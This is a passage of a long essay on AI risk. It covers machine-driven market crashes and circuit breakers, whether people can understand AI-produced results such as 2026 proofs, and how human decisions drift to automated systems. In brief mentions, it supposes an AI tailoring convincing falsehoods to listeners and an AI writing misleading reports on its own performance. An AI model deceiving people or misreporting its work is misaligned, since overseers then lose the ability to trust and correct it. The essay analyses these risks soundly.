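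Johnson and colleagues had doubted that regulation was responsible, because crashes and spikes were about equally common and a rule aimed at falling prices would affect only crashes. They ruled regulation out in the University of Miami's announcement, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013). But the rules that Golub and colleagues blame apply to buyers as well as sellers, so they would produce both crashes and spikes. Golub and colleagues still think fast traders are probably responsible, since ordinary investors can't send sweep orders. The two groups disagree about whether these events need many interacting programs or only one impatient trader.

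Later work favours the explanation that mini flash crashes come from a single impatient trader. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, studied 5,529 events in large American stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, a single order moved the price by at least half a percent, and a person could have sent that order. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so the exact sequence of trades within an event is less certain.

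Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with finer data on 100 heavily traded stocks a year. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines shares had 444 of the 2021 events on one day in January, during a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet against a stock must buy it as the price rises. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, a sign that few orders were waiting. The patterns resembled those of 2007 and 2008, although machines had since taken over most of the trading that people did then. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a shortage of waiting orders matters more than whether people or machines are trading. But many programs cancelling their orders at the same moment could also cause a shortage, and the study lacked the full order books that might show whether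 this happened.

The sub-second events are therefore real, and no person can intervene while one is happening. The evidence for a distinct all-machine phase is weaker, because one large order in a thin market can produce the same price movement in the same time.

The 2008 financial crisis probably caused most of the extra events that occurred during it. Johnson and colleagues also suggest a link with the crisis, but they compare the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage that come before a break. They found that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. The timing fits better with the crisis causing the events, because October 2008 alone had 2,919 of them, about 16 percent of the five-year total, and Lehman Brothers had already filed for bankruptcy in September. Braun and colleagues find that large orders become more likely in a crisis, and that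 they move prices most in stocks with sparse order books. Goldman Sachs, whose book had many gaps, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose book was full, had nine.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous machine-driven crash was much slower, and it affected the whole American market. It began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The timeline below uses New York time and mostly follows the official report by two US regulators, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length. Some details of the minutes before the low come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the Accenture price comes from CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades.

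| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Prices are already volatile and orders scarce. A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The program aims to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast traders and other buyers absorb the selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls about 5 percent in four and a half minutes. In one stretch of about 15 seconds, fast traders trade 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another. |
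| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady and soon begin to rise. |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at one cent, even though the E-mini is recovering. |
| 3:00 | Since 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities have gone through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. |
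| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the fall. |

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. When fast traders pass contracts back and forth, trading volume rises without any new long-term buyers. The fund's program set its selling rate by volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could reach them.

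The trigger is still disputed. According to Golub and colleagues, the data firm Nanex found that the fund's program had waited for buyers to come to it and had done most of its selling after the low. Nanex put more blame on delays in the price feeds. The official figures partly support Nanex's account, since the program had sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, while long-term sellers as a group had sold about 80,000.

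The five-second stop worked in the E-mini, but individual shares had no pause that applied on every trading venue. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, but the price kept falling because orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers. That evening the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at a price at least 60 percent away from the share's 2:40 price.

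### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. On the day of the crash, the market-wide breaker required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, but the Dow fell almost 9 percent, so it did not trigger. The stock exchange IEX (2020) reports that the thresholds were later tightened and tied to the S&P 500 instead. Trading now stops when that index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close, according to *Market-wide circuit breakers* by the trading firm Optiver.

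Individual stocks got their own circuit breakers in June 2010, five weeks after the crash. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced these with price bands, a system called "limit up-limit down". As Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a computer averages the prices of each stock's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 percent, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. When orders reach the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel them. If they don't, trading in that stock stops on every exchange for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

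Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that most stocks that hit the edge of their band moved away from it within 15 seconds, so the bands often dealt with a brief shortage of orders without a halt. They also found that halts were rarer in large stocks than under the 2010 breakers, but more common in small ones. The number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of obvious errors, did not fall.

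The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when they halted trading in many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, traces the halts to a surge in trading just as other traders withdrew their orders. The SEC found that 60 percent of that day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows, according to FactSet, so the bands often interrupted a recovery. The exchanges later changed how they set a stock's first reference price of the day when it doesn't trade in the opening auction. Halts then fell by more than 75 percent, according to *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, by Hughes. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands further, and the committee that runs them is preparing bands for overnight trading.

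These measures have not ended the sub-second events. About a dozen a day still occurred in American stocks when *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* appeared, and many market participants had stopped tracking them. A move of 0.8 percent is well within a 5 percent band, so only the rare larger events trigger the rules.

In March 2020, fear of the coronavirus triggered the market-wide breaker four times. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) notes that the S&P 500 still lost 7.6 and 9.5 percent on two of those days, and that critics think investors may rush to sell before a halt locks them in. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts brought buyers back to the hardest-hit stocks. These halts gave people 15 minutes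 to think about real news, so they are weaker evidence about whether a halt can stop a crash that machines start.

### Real-time control and control through rules

In stock markets, people have lost real-time control of single fast events, meaning they can no longer change the course of one while it is happening. They still have control through rules, which means they decide beforehand what a system may do and what will stop it, let machines apply those decisions, and revise them later. Nobody at the Chicago exchange had to decide within half a second to stop the E-mini, because people had already written the rule that stopped it. People also cancelled the worst trades that evening and redesigned the safeguards over the following years.

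Markets are unusually easy to govern in this way. Public trades go through exchanges that regulators supervise, a five-minute halt does little harm, and the exchanges can reverse a sale. In the Miami announcement, Johnson suggested applying his team's work to cyber-attacks and cyber-warfare. But attackers don't need an exchange's permission to act, and nobody can reverse the theft of a password.

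Rules also take time to write. The first circuit breakers for single stocks took five weeks, but the full system of price bands was not in place until May 2014, four years after the crash. If trading programs change quickly in the meantime, a simple limit on price moves should hold up better than a rule written for a particular kind of program, because it applies to all traders, however they work.

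There is still little evidence about newer AI traders. In a 2018 BarclayHedge poll, 56 percent of the hedge funds that replied used AI or machine learning in their investing, but that doesn't show how such systems behave when they interact. The crowding model suggests a danger that doesn't depend on extreme speed. If many funds give the same news to the same few AI models, they may end up using only a few strategies. The nine-agent experiment described earlier also suggests this, since copies of one model shared resources better when each had a different number in its prompt. Such crowding might develop over minutes, as in the Flash Crash. Price bands would limit the damage in any one stock but wouldn't prevent the crowding.

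People can revise rules sensibly only if they can find out what went wrong. Regulators needed almost five months and 104 pages to explain 36 minutes of trading. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to measure what fast traders cost the slower firms that keep a market supplied with orders. They could not, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the two regulators, closed academic access to the data after the researchers published their first results.

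## Whether people can understand what advanced AI does

Regulators were slow to explain the Flash Crash, but most people can follow their explanation. Link 4 also contains the stronger claim that AI systems will think too strangely for people ever to understand them.

### Checking, explaining and predicting

Understanding a machine can mean being able to check its results, explain them, or predict what it will do next. Checking a result means establishing that it is correct. Explaining it means knowing why it is correct, well enough to use the idea elsewhere.

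People can check, explain or predict something without being able to do the other two. Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing how somebody found the factors. Meteorologists can explain thunderstorms but can't predict where one will form three weeks from now. A beginner can predict that a chess program will beat her without being able to explain or predict its moves.

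What people need to understand about an AI system depends on what they want from it. A company that wants a faster algorithm only needs to check that the algorithm works. A scientist who wants to build on the algorithm has to know why it works. Anyone deciding whether to let a system run unattended has to predict its behaviour, because there is no result to check yet.

### Dogs, compression and the weather

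Conitzer describes three levels of AI that successful self-improvement might produce. At the first, AI hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily than today's AI does, but it interacts with the physical world only through existing kinds of connection. At the second, it runs factories full of robots, builds new factories and perhaps sends out space probes, but it still reasons in terms people can understand. At the third, it conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way, and people see the world change without understanding what is happening.

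At the third level, people couldn't give a useful opinion even if the AI wanted one. Conitzer compares it to asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't choose between the countries. Even after the move, it understands little of what has happened and nothing about the alternative.

Conitzer doesn't estimate how likely this is, but he suggests people may already be near a limit with quantum physics, which they can calculate but hardly picture. He imagines aliens with a poor intuition for ordinary mechanics who can predict the outcome of any experiment with moving bodies but never think of the wheel. Physicists have a similarly poor intuition for quantum mechanics and still invented the transistor and the laser, so calculation can make up for some missing intuition. But nobody knows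 which quantum inventions people have missed because they lack that intuition.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will inevitably fail to understand some decisions of a superintelligent system. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. Suppose a neural network weighs 100 facts about each mortgage applicant. Listing all 100 facts and every weight would be useless to a rejected applicant, while giving only the top two facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 also counted.

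Hardly any explanation has ever met this standard. The bank could tell the applicant that the system would have approved the loan if she had owed $5,000 less. This explanation leaves out most of the 100 facts, but it can be exactly true, the bank can confirm it by running the network again with the lower debt, and the applicant can act on it.

Yampolskiy also gives a mathematical argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the system's full description without losing anything relevant, so he treats explaining as a form of lossless compression. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. The counting is correct, but it applies to arbitrary strings. Fewer than 1 in 500 random strings can shrink by at least ten bits, yet computers routinely shrink English text by more than half, because text has patterns. A system that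 has learned from the world has learned patterns too, and the theorem doesn't establish how far those will compress.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has finitely many possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But people can understand something without having a separate mental state for each of its states. Children who learn long addition, for example, understand how to add numbers of any length. Yampolskiy expects a barrier at concepts that would take an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult a concept is.

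Yampolskiy's idea of a perfect explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A patient player could check every line of play and still not see what had made the sacrifice worth considering, so this kind of explanation lets people verify a decision without helping them understand it. His more practical worry is that a capable system could tailor a convincing falsehood to its listener. People have some protection against this only if they can check the explanation themselves.

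Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running them. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. Wolfram discovered in the 1980s that even tiny programs can behave in very complex ways. Some of them just colour a row of cells black or white, and each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its neighbours.

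Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, proposes that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations, so a brain has no general advantage over a system it tries to predict. Engineers who look inside an irreducible AI system can follow a few steps, but they won't find a simple explanation of why it did what it did. Tests can't show how it will respond to an event that has never happened, and no set of rules can guarantee that it will never do anything bad. Wolfram expects people to live beside a "civilization of AIs" as they live with the weather, and to suffer an occasional AI version of a hurricane. He thinks this will be hard at first because people haven't had time to adapt to AI as they have to nature.

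Irreducible systems also have some features that people can predict, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. In one of the cell programs, for example, the leftmost cell might always stay black. Designers can build in such pockets. Price bands, for instance, let people predict that no stock will trade outside its band, even though nobody can predict what thousands of trading programs will do tomorrow. Engineers can also copy a program and run the copy first, which they can't do with the weather. This works well for a system on its own but badly in a market, where what each program does depends on all the others.

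In 2023 Wolfram believed that ChatGPT's computations were too shallow to be irreducible in practice. Data passed through its network once for each piece of text it produced, and it could do deeper computation only by feeding a great deal of its own text back in. Current models do this when they reason for hours about a problem, so his argument about irreducibility applies better to them than it did to ChatGPT then.

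### What "given time" concedes

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that any other mind can. He told Patel in the podcast interview *David Deutsch* that the brain can run any computer program and is limited only by its speed and memory. He thinks people can extend both, because any technology that lets a machine think faster can also help a person do so. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas are as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that no extra hardware would help. Deutsch replies that any special organ needed to understand such ideas would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial part could do its job.

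Deutsch also argues that a slow brain is less of a handicap than it sounds. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he says that a chess player looks at the board and tries to understand the position instead of going through every option. A person with a good explanation can skip most of the steps a machine would take.

Critics in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* object that a large enough difference in speed and memory becomes a difference in kind. A person with unlimited paper and time could follow the rules for computing a gigantic number and still be unable to say anything about the result. One commenter remarks that as a small child he could have learned to carry out every step of a logical calculation without knowing why he was doing it, and that he could not have worked out a step he had forgotten.

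The objection separates two of the three abilities, checking an argument and understanding it. If the brain can run any program, people can check any argument step by step, given enough time and paper, but they may not be able to combine the steps into an explanation they understand. Deutsch answers that explaining is also a program, so a brain can run it, but that program might need more memory than a brain has.

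Even if people could understand anything "given time", they could still fall behind a fast machine. Suppose a machine does a thousand days of human thinking in a day. Someone who retraced one day of its work would finish almost three years later, and by then the machine would have worked for another thousand days. Deutsch's remedy is to add hardware to the brain, which is a form of merging, so his defence of human understanding supports part of link 6.

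Deutsch's view also allows for people who could understand something but never will. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing in the man's brain prevents him from learning it, but he will never want it enough to do the work. Most people are in that position with most of science. Deutsch is talking about what people could understand, while link 4 depends on what somebody will understand in time to act on it.

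The thousand-day example assumes that the person has to retrace the whole search. But a long search may end in an idea that takes an afternoon to learn. We can look at how often AI's ideas are this quick to learn, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and mathematicians began reading the proofs.

### Certain without knowing why

In mathematics, checking a proof is unusually easy to separate from explaining it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". Checking such a list requires no insight, so a computer can do it. The program that most mathematicians now use for this is Lean.

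Lean can make people certain that a proof is correct even when it is too long for anyone to check by hand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code for their proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would take about 600 days to finish it.

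When Lean checks a proof, people still have to read what the theorem states. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication comes with a short file that defines exactly what Lean checks. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) found that the file covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the main theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division. This makes little difference to the exponent, but only someone who understood the definitions could have noticed the mismatch. Some AI results also come without Lean code, including three algebraic geometry manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October because of a sign error.

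The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows how large the gap between checking a proof and explaining it can be when the proof first appears. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows of the table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the conjecture a few hours apart. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the number of steps needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the table.

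Both proofs came with Lean code. No mathematician had yet worked through all of Anthropic's proof by hand, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considered the proofs more certain than an ordinary journal article. "From what little I understand so far", he described a difficult compression step that leads up to diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. He couldn't yet tell how the proofs got around one of the known obstacles to results of this kind.

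People understand one half of the matrix multiplication result better than the other. Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns in the obvious way takes about *n*^3 multiplications. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected better methods to eventually bring it down to 2. On 2 October OpenAI released a method that achieves 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs. Rafael Pass gave an independent construction, and three others extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind and showed that this sort of argument can't go below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had also appeared by 27 October.

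The other half, which OpenAI published on 24 November, proves that no method can do better. The proof takes 111 pages and relies on several companion papers. It assumes that a better method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, so the better method can't exist. Maier could explain this outline within a week, but he knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the long middle part. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found an important result in the paper that OpenAI had not noticed. The result, about how hard it is to test whether all the items in a list are different, was only a step towards the theorem.

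### Experts who caught up

Specialists who have spent weeks on a machine's proof have generally come to understand it. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams went furthest, working on two classic problems. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other asks for the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The textbook method for 3SUM takes about *n*^2 steps for *n* numbers, and specialists had come to treat this as a limit, apart from very small savings. Claude found a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. It saves only about 1 percent of the steps even for a million numbers, but it refutes a hypothesis on which researchers had based many other results.

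*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains the idea in a way that other specialists can use. The problem comes down to multiplying two tables when only a few entries of the product matter. Claude's method starts from a 1982 algorithm and leaves out the operations that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with a different algorithm and failed, and they could now see which properties of the 1982 algorithm made it work. They simplified and strengthened the result and applied it to further problems. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared the same month.

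Unlike most readers of AI proofs, they had help. Anthropic had shared the result with them privately and paid them so that they could publish a readable version. OpenAI released its 372 papers all at once on 6 October, and at first almost nobody understood any of them, as Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day.

One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since about 2009. The conjecture is that, for a large set of simple equations, finding a solution that satisfies just 1 percent of them can be as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check, even if some solution satisfies 99 percent. On the first evening, Moshkovitz wrote that the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she couldn't read it without help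 from an AI model.

She then spent nearly all her time working on it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. Just over three weeks later, she gave two whiteboard talks on the proof. By then she could name its main innovation, a new kind of code that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and had picked out a couple of smaller ideas that were useful on their own.

On the first evening, nobody could have told whether the paper was badly written or relied on concepts that people can't grasp. Over the following weeks, it became clear that the writing was a large part of the problem. This is a reason not to treat every baffling AI result as a sign of Conitzer's third level. It also shows how people may catch up in practice, with an AI model as their guide. That is fairly safe in mathematics, where Lean can catch errors in the model's argument, but few other subjects have a comparable way to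 check.

These cases are still a weak test of the third level. People posed all the problems in human concepts, so the answers had to connect with those concepts at the start and the end. The experts also picked famous results that they badly wanted to understand. An AI that chose its own questions might use ideas much less connected to ours.

Klainerman doubts that a correct proof is worth much unless somebody can learn from it. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but they use Évariste Galois's later theory every day because it explains which equations have such formulas and why. Klainerman finds OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are so complicated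 and unphysical. People also write proofs that are hard to learn from. His own work with colleagues on the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows what makes it work.

### Wrong answer keys and chess lessons

Programs like Lean can't check most answers in physics, so people rely on solutions written by experts, which contain many mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using its normal tools, had got several wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found that all but one of the apparent errors came from subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions.

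This problem affects more than one test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists re-examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known exam for AI. Graders had rejected a model's answer to each one. The specialists attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the exam, 4 to the graders and only 8 to the model. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another benchmark, on the physics of materials.

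The experts could still recognise the right answer, but only when a disagreement made them look again. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its answer is marked correct, so a review of rejected answers will never find the mistake. Such shared mistakes may become more common as models learn more of the literature that the experts know.

Chess offers evidence on whether an AI's ideas can be explained to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that might represent chess ideas. They kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that another neural network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these ideas, first alone and then with AlphaZero's moves shown. All four did better on new positions afterwards.

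Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles, and four players is a small group. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn new ideas from a machine that no human can beat. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers had discarded the ones that were hard to teach. They also studied a finished program, whose play didn't change during the project.

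### Six expert-years

Even if people could understand every result, there might be too many to read. If each of 300 results takes one expert a week, reading them all would take one person about six years. A week is probably too little for the hardest ones. The Unique Games proof occupied Moshkovitz for about three weeks, and at least three other specialists studied it with her. If all four had worked on it full time for those three weeks, it would have taken 12 weeks of expert work.

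| Expert-weeks per result | 300 results | 3,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 60 years |
| 3 | 18 years | 180 years |
| 12 | 72 years | 720 years |

These totals are large for one person but not for a profession. A thousand mathematicians could do 72 years of reading in less than a month if each of them could read any paper. But only a handful of people may know enough about a given problem to start, and they may all want to read the same famous proof, so results that interest nobody in particular could go permanently unread.

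Reading a result and discovering one take similar amounts of time. Aaronson heard that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, for roughly three hours each. That comes to 12,000 hours for 372 results, or about 32 hours per result, a little less than a working week. But OpenAI can run thousands of copies of the model at once. A company with enough chips can increase the number of discoveries tenfold in a year, whereas a new specialist takes many years to train. Klainerman worries that there may even be fewer specialists in future, because doctoral students learn by extending other people's work and can now have AI do it for them.

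Mathematicians never read most of one another's papers, but nearly every earlier theorem had at least one person who understood it, its author. There may be no one who understands a result produced by AI. Aaronson thinks that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some practical. Otherwise, he adds, people would have to leave both understanding and applying the ideas to AI.

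### Results last, but systems change

A theorem will still be true if people take years to understand it, but an AI system may be replaced before anyone understands it. If specialists need six months to understand how a model behaves, and its developer replaces it every three months, the model will be two versions out of date by the time they finish. Some of what they learned will apply to the new version, but nobody will know how much without studying it.

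Understanding a system's results also does little to help people predict what it will do next. A mathematician who can explain the Unique Games proof still doesn't know which problem the model will solve next. At dinner one evening in November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and woke up the next morning to the news that AI had proved it. A few days later, after VP ≠ VNP had also been settled, he wrote that he had no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day or in a year.

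In an AI ecology, people would also have to understand how systems interact. Fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, and any pair may behave in ways that neither system does alone, much as the teams of Claude agents did in the sepsis test. If owners replace a few of the 50 systems every week, many pairs will be gone before anyone has examined them.

People can monitor some populations that no one understands in detail. Economists track millions of firms through prices and employment figures, and can often tell that something is going wrong without being able to explain what any one firm is doing. Wolfram expects knowledge about AI systems to be of this kind, closer to psychology or social science than to exact science. Such knowledge might be enough for a regulator deciding when to slow a market down. It would not help a patient or borrower judge a particular decision, and they may just accept what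 the system recommends.

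## How decisions pass from people to machines

A patient usually can't judge a surgeon's advice, but she still has power over the surgeon because she can refuse the operation, see someone else, or sue if it goes badly. In most parts of life, people rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so failing to understand AI systems doesn't by itself cause link 5, in which decisions pass from people to those systems.

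The patient has this power only if she can tell whether the operation failed and there are other surgeons. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that delegation doesn't disempower a society as long as its people keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI. A homeowner, for example, can have a warm house without deciding when the boiler comes on.

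All of these conditions can fail. People may not notice bad results if the AI also writes the reports on its own performance. Changing suppliers makes little difference if they all build on the same few models. People can't credibly threaten to dismiss a system if nobody else can do its work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for keeping up visible output by running down the skills, review and apprenticeships that reliable work needs. An accounting firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but ten years later it may have no senior accountants who could take the work back.

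### From advice to no human step

Companies rarely hand over a decision all at once. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system to help with claims. Its use might develop like this:

1. **Advice.** A clerk reads each claim, forms a view and then looks at what the system suggests.
2. **Routine approval.** The system drafts the decision. The clerk checks it against the file and signs it.
3. **Approval without real review.** The clerk now gets 200 drafts a day, or one every two and a half minutes, and hasn't found a mistake in weeks. She glances at each one and signs.
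4. **No human step.** The system pays or refuses claims itself, and people see only complaints and monthly totals.

The clerk stops deciding claims once she signs off on them without checking, even though she officially decides every claim until the company removes her from the process. This change can happen without anyone announcing it. By the time the company considers removing her, it can truthfully say that she adds very little.

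### Judges who overrule the score

In Conitzer's bail example, a judge might never go against the AI's "high-risk" label. He argues that if experienced judges already defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it very hard to resist a superhuman AI's arguments about an even more capable AI.

Real judges are less deferential than he suggests. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending were no different from those of judges who saw no score. Other studies also found that judges often overruled the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges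 rely on the scores too much. The 70 percent figure overstates the scores' influence, since judges would have made many of the same decisions without them.

Overruling an algorithm's score can make a decision better or worse. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked up relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed more defendants with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

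These scores are a weak test of Conitzer's larger worry, because most come from simple formulas. The one in the field trial combines nine factors. On a scale of predictive performance where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, pretrial tools fall between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge also can't get a reply from a score when objecting to it. Judges do seem to defer more to advisers they trust, since a 1975 study found that they set bail almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

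### Fluent answers that are wrong

Chatbots are more persuasive than risk scores because they answer nearly any question fluently and confidently. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, to separate trust in the AI from the benefit of good advice.

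In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6 percent. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9 percent of the time and people without it 28 percent. The people with AI must therefore have replaced some correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

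Financial incentives helped a little. When participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI consulted it slightly less often and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 percent, but they still almost never declined to answer.

The participants had no way of knowing that this adviser was so bad. A chatbot's answer to a factual question is usually better than a guess, so following it was a reasonable habit that failed here. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

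Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found similar deference on problems people could have solved themselves. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers secretly varied whether the AI's advice was right. The 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73 percent of the time and overruled it 20 percent of the time, as Kyle Orland reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The researchers use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

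In another of their experiments, with 450 people, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A claims clerk seldom gets instant feedback, and she may never find out that she wrongly refused a claim if the customer doesn't complain.

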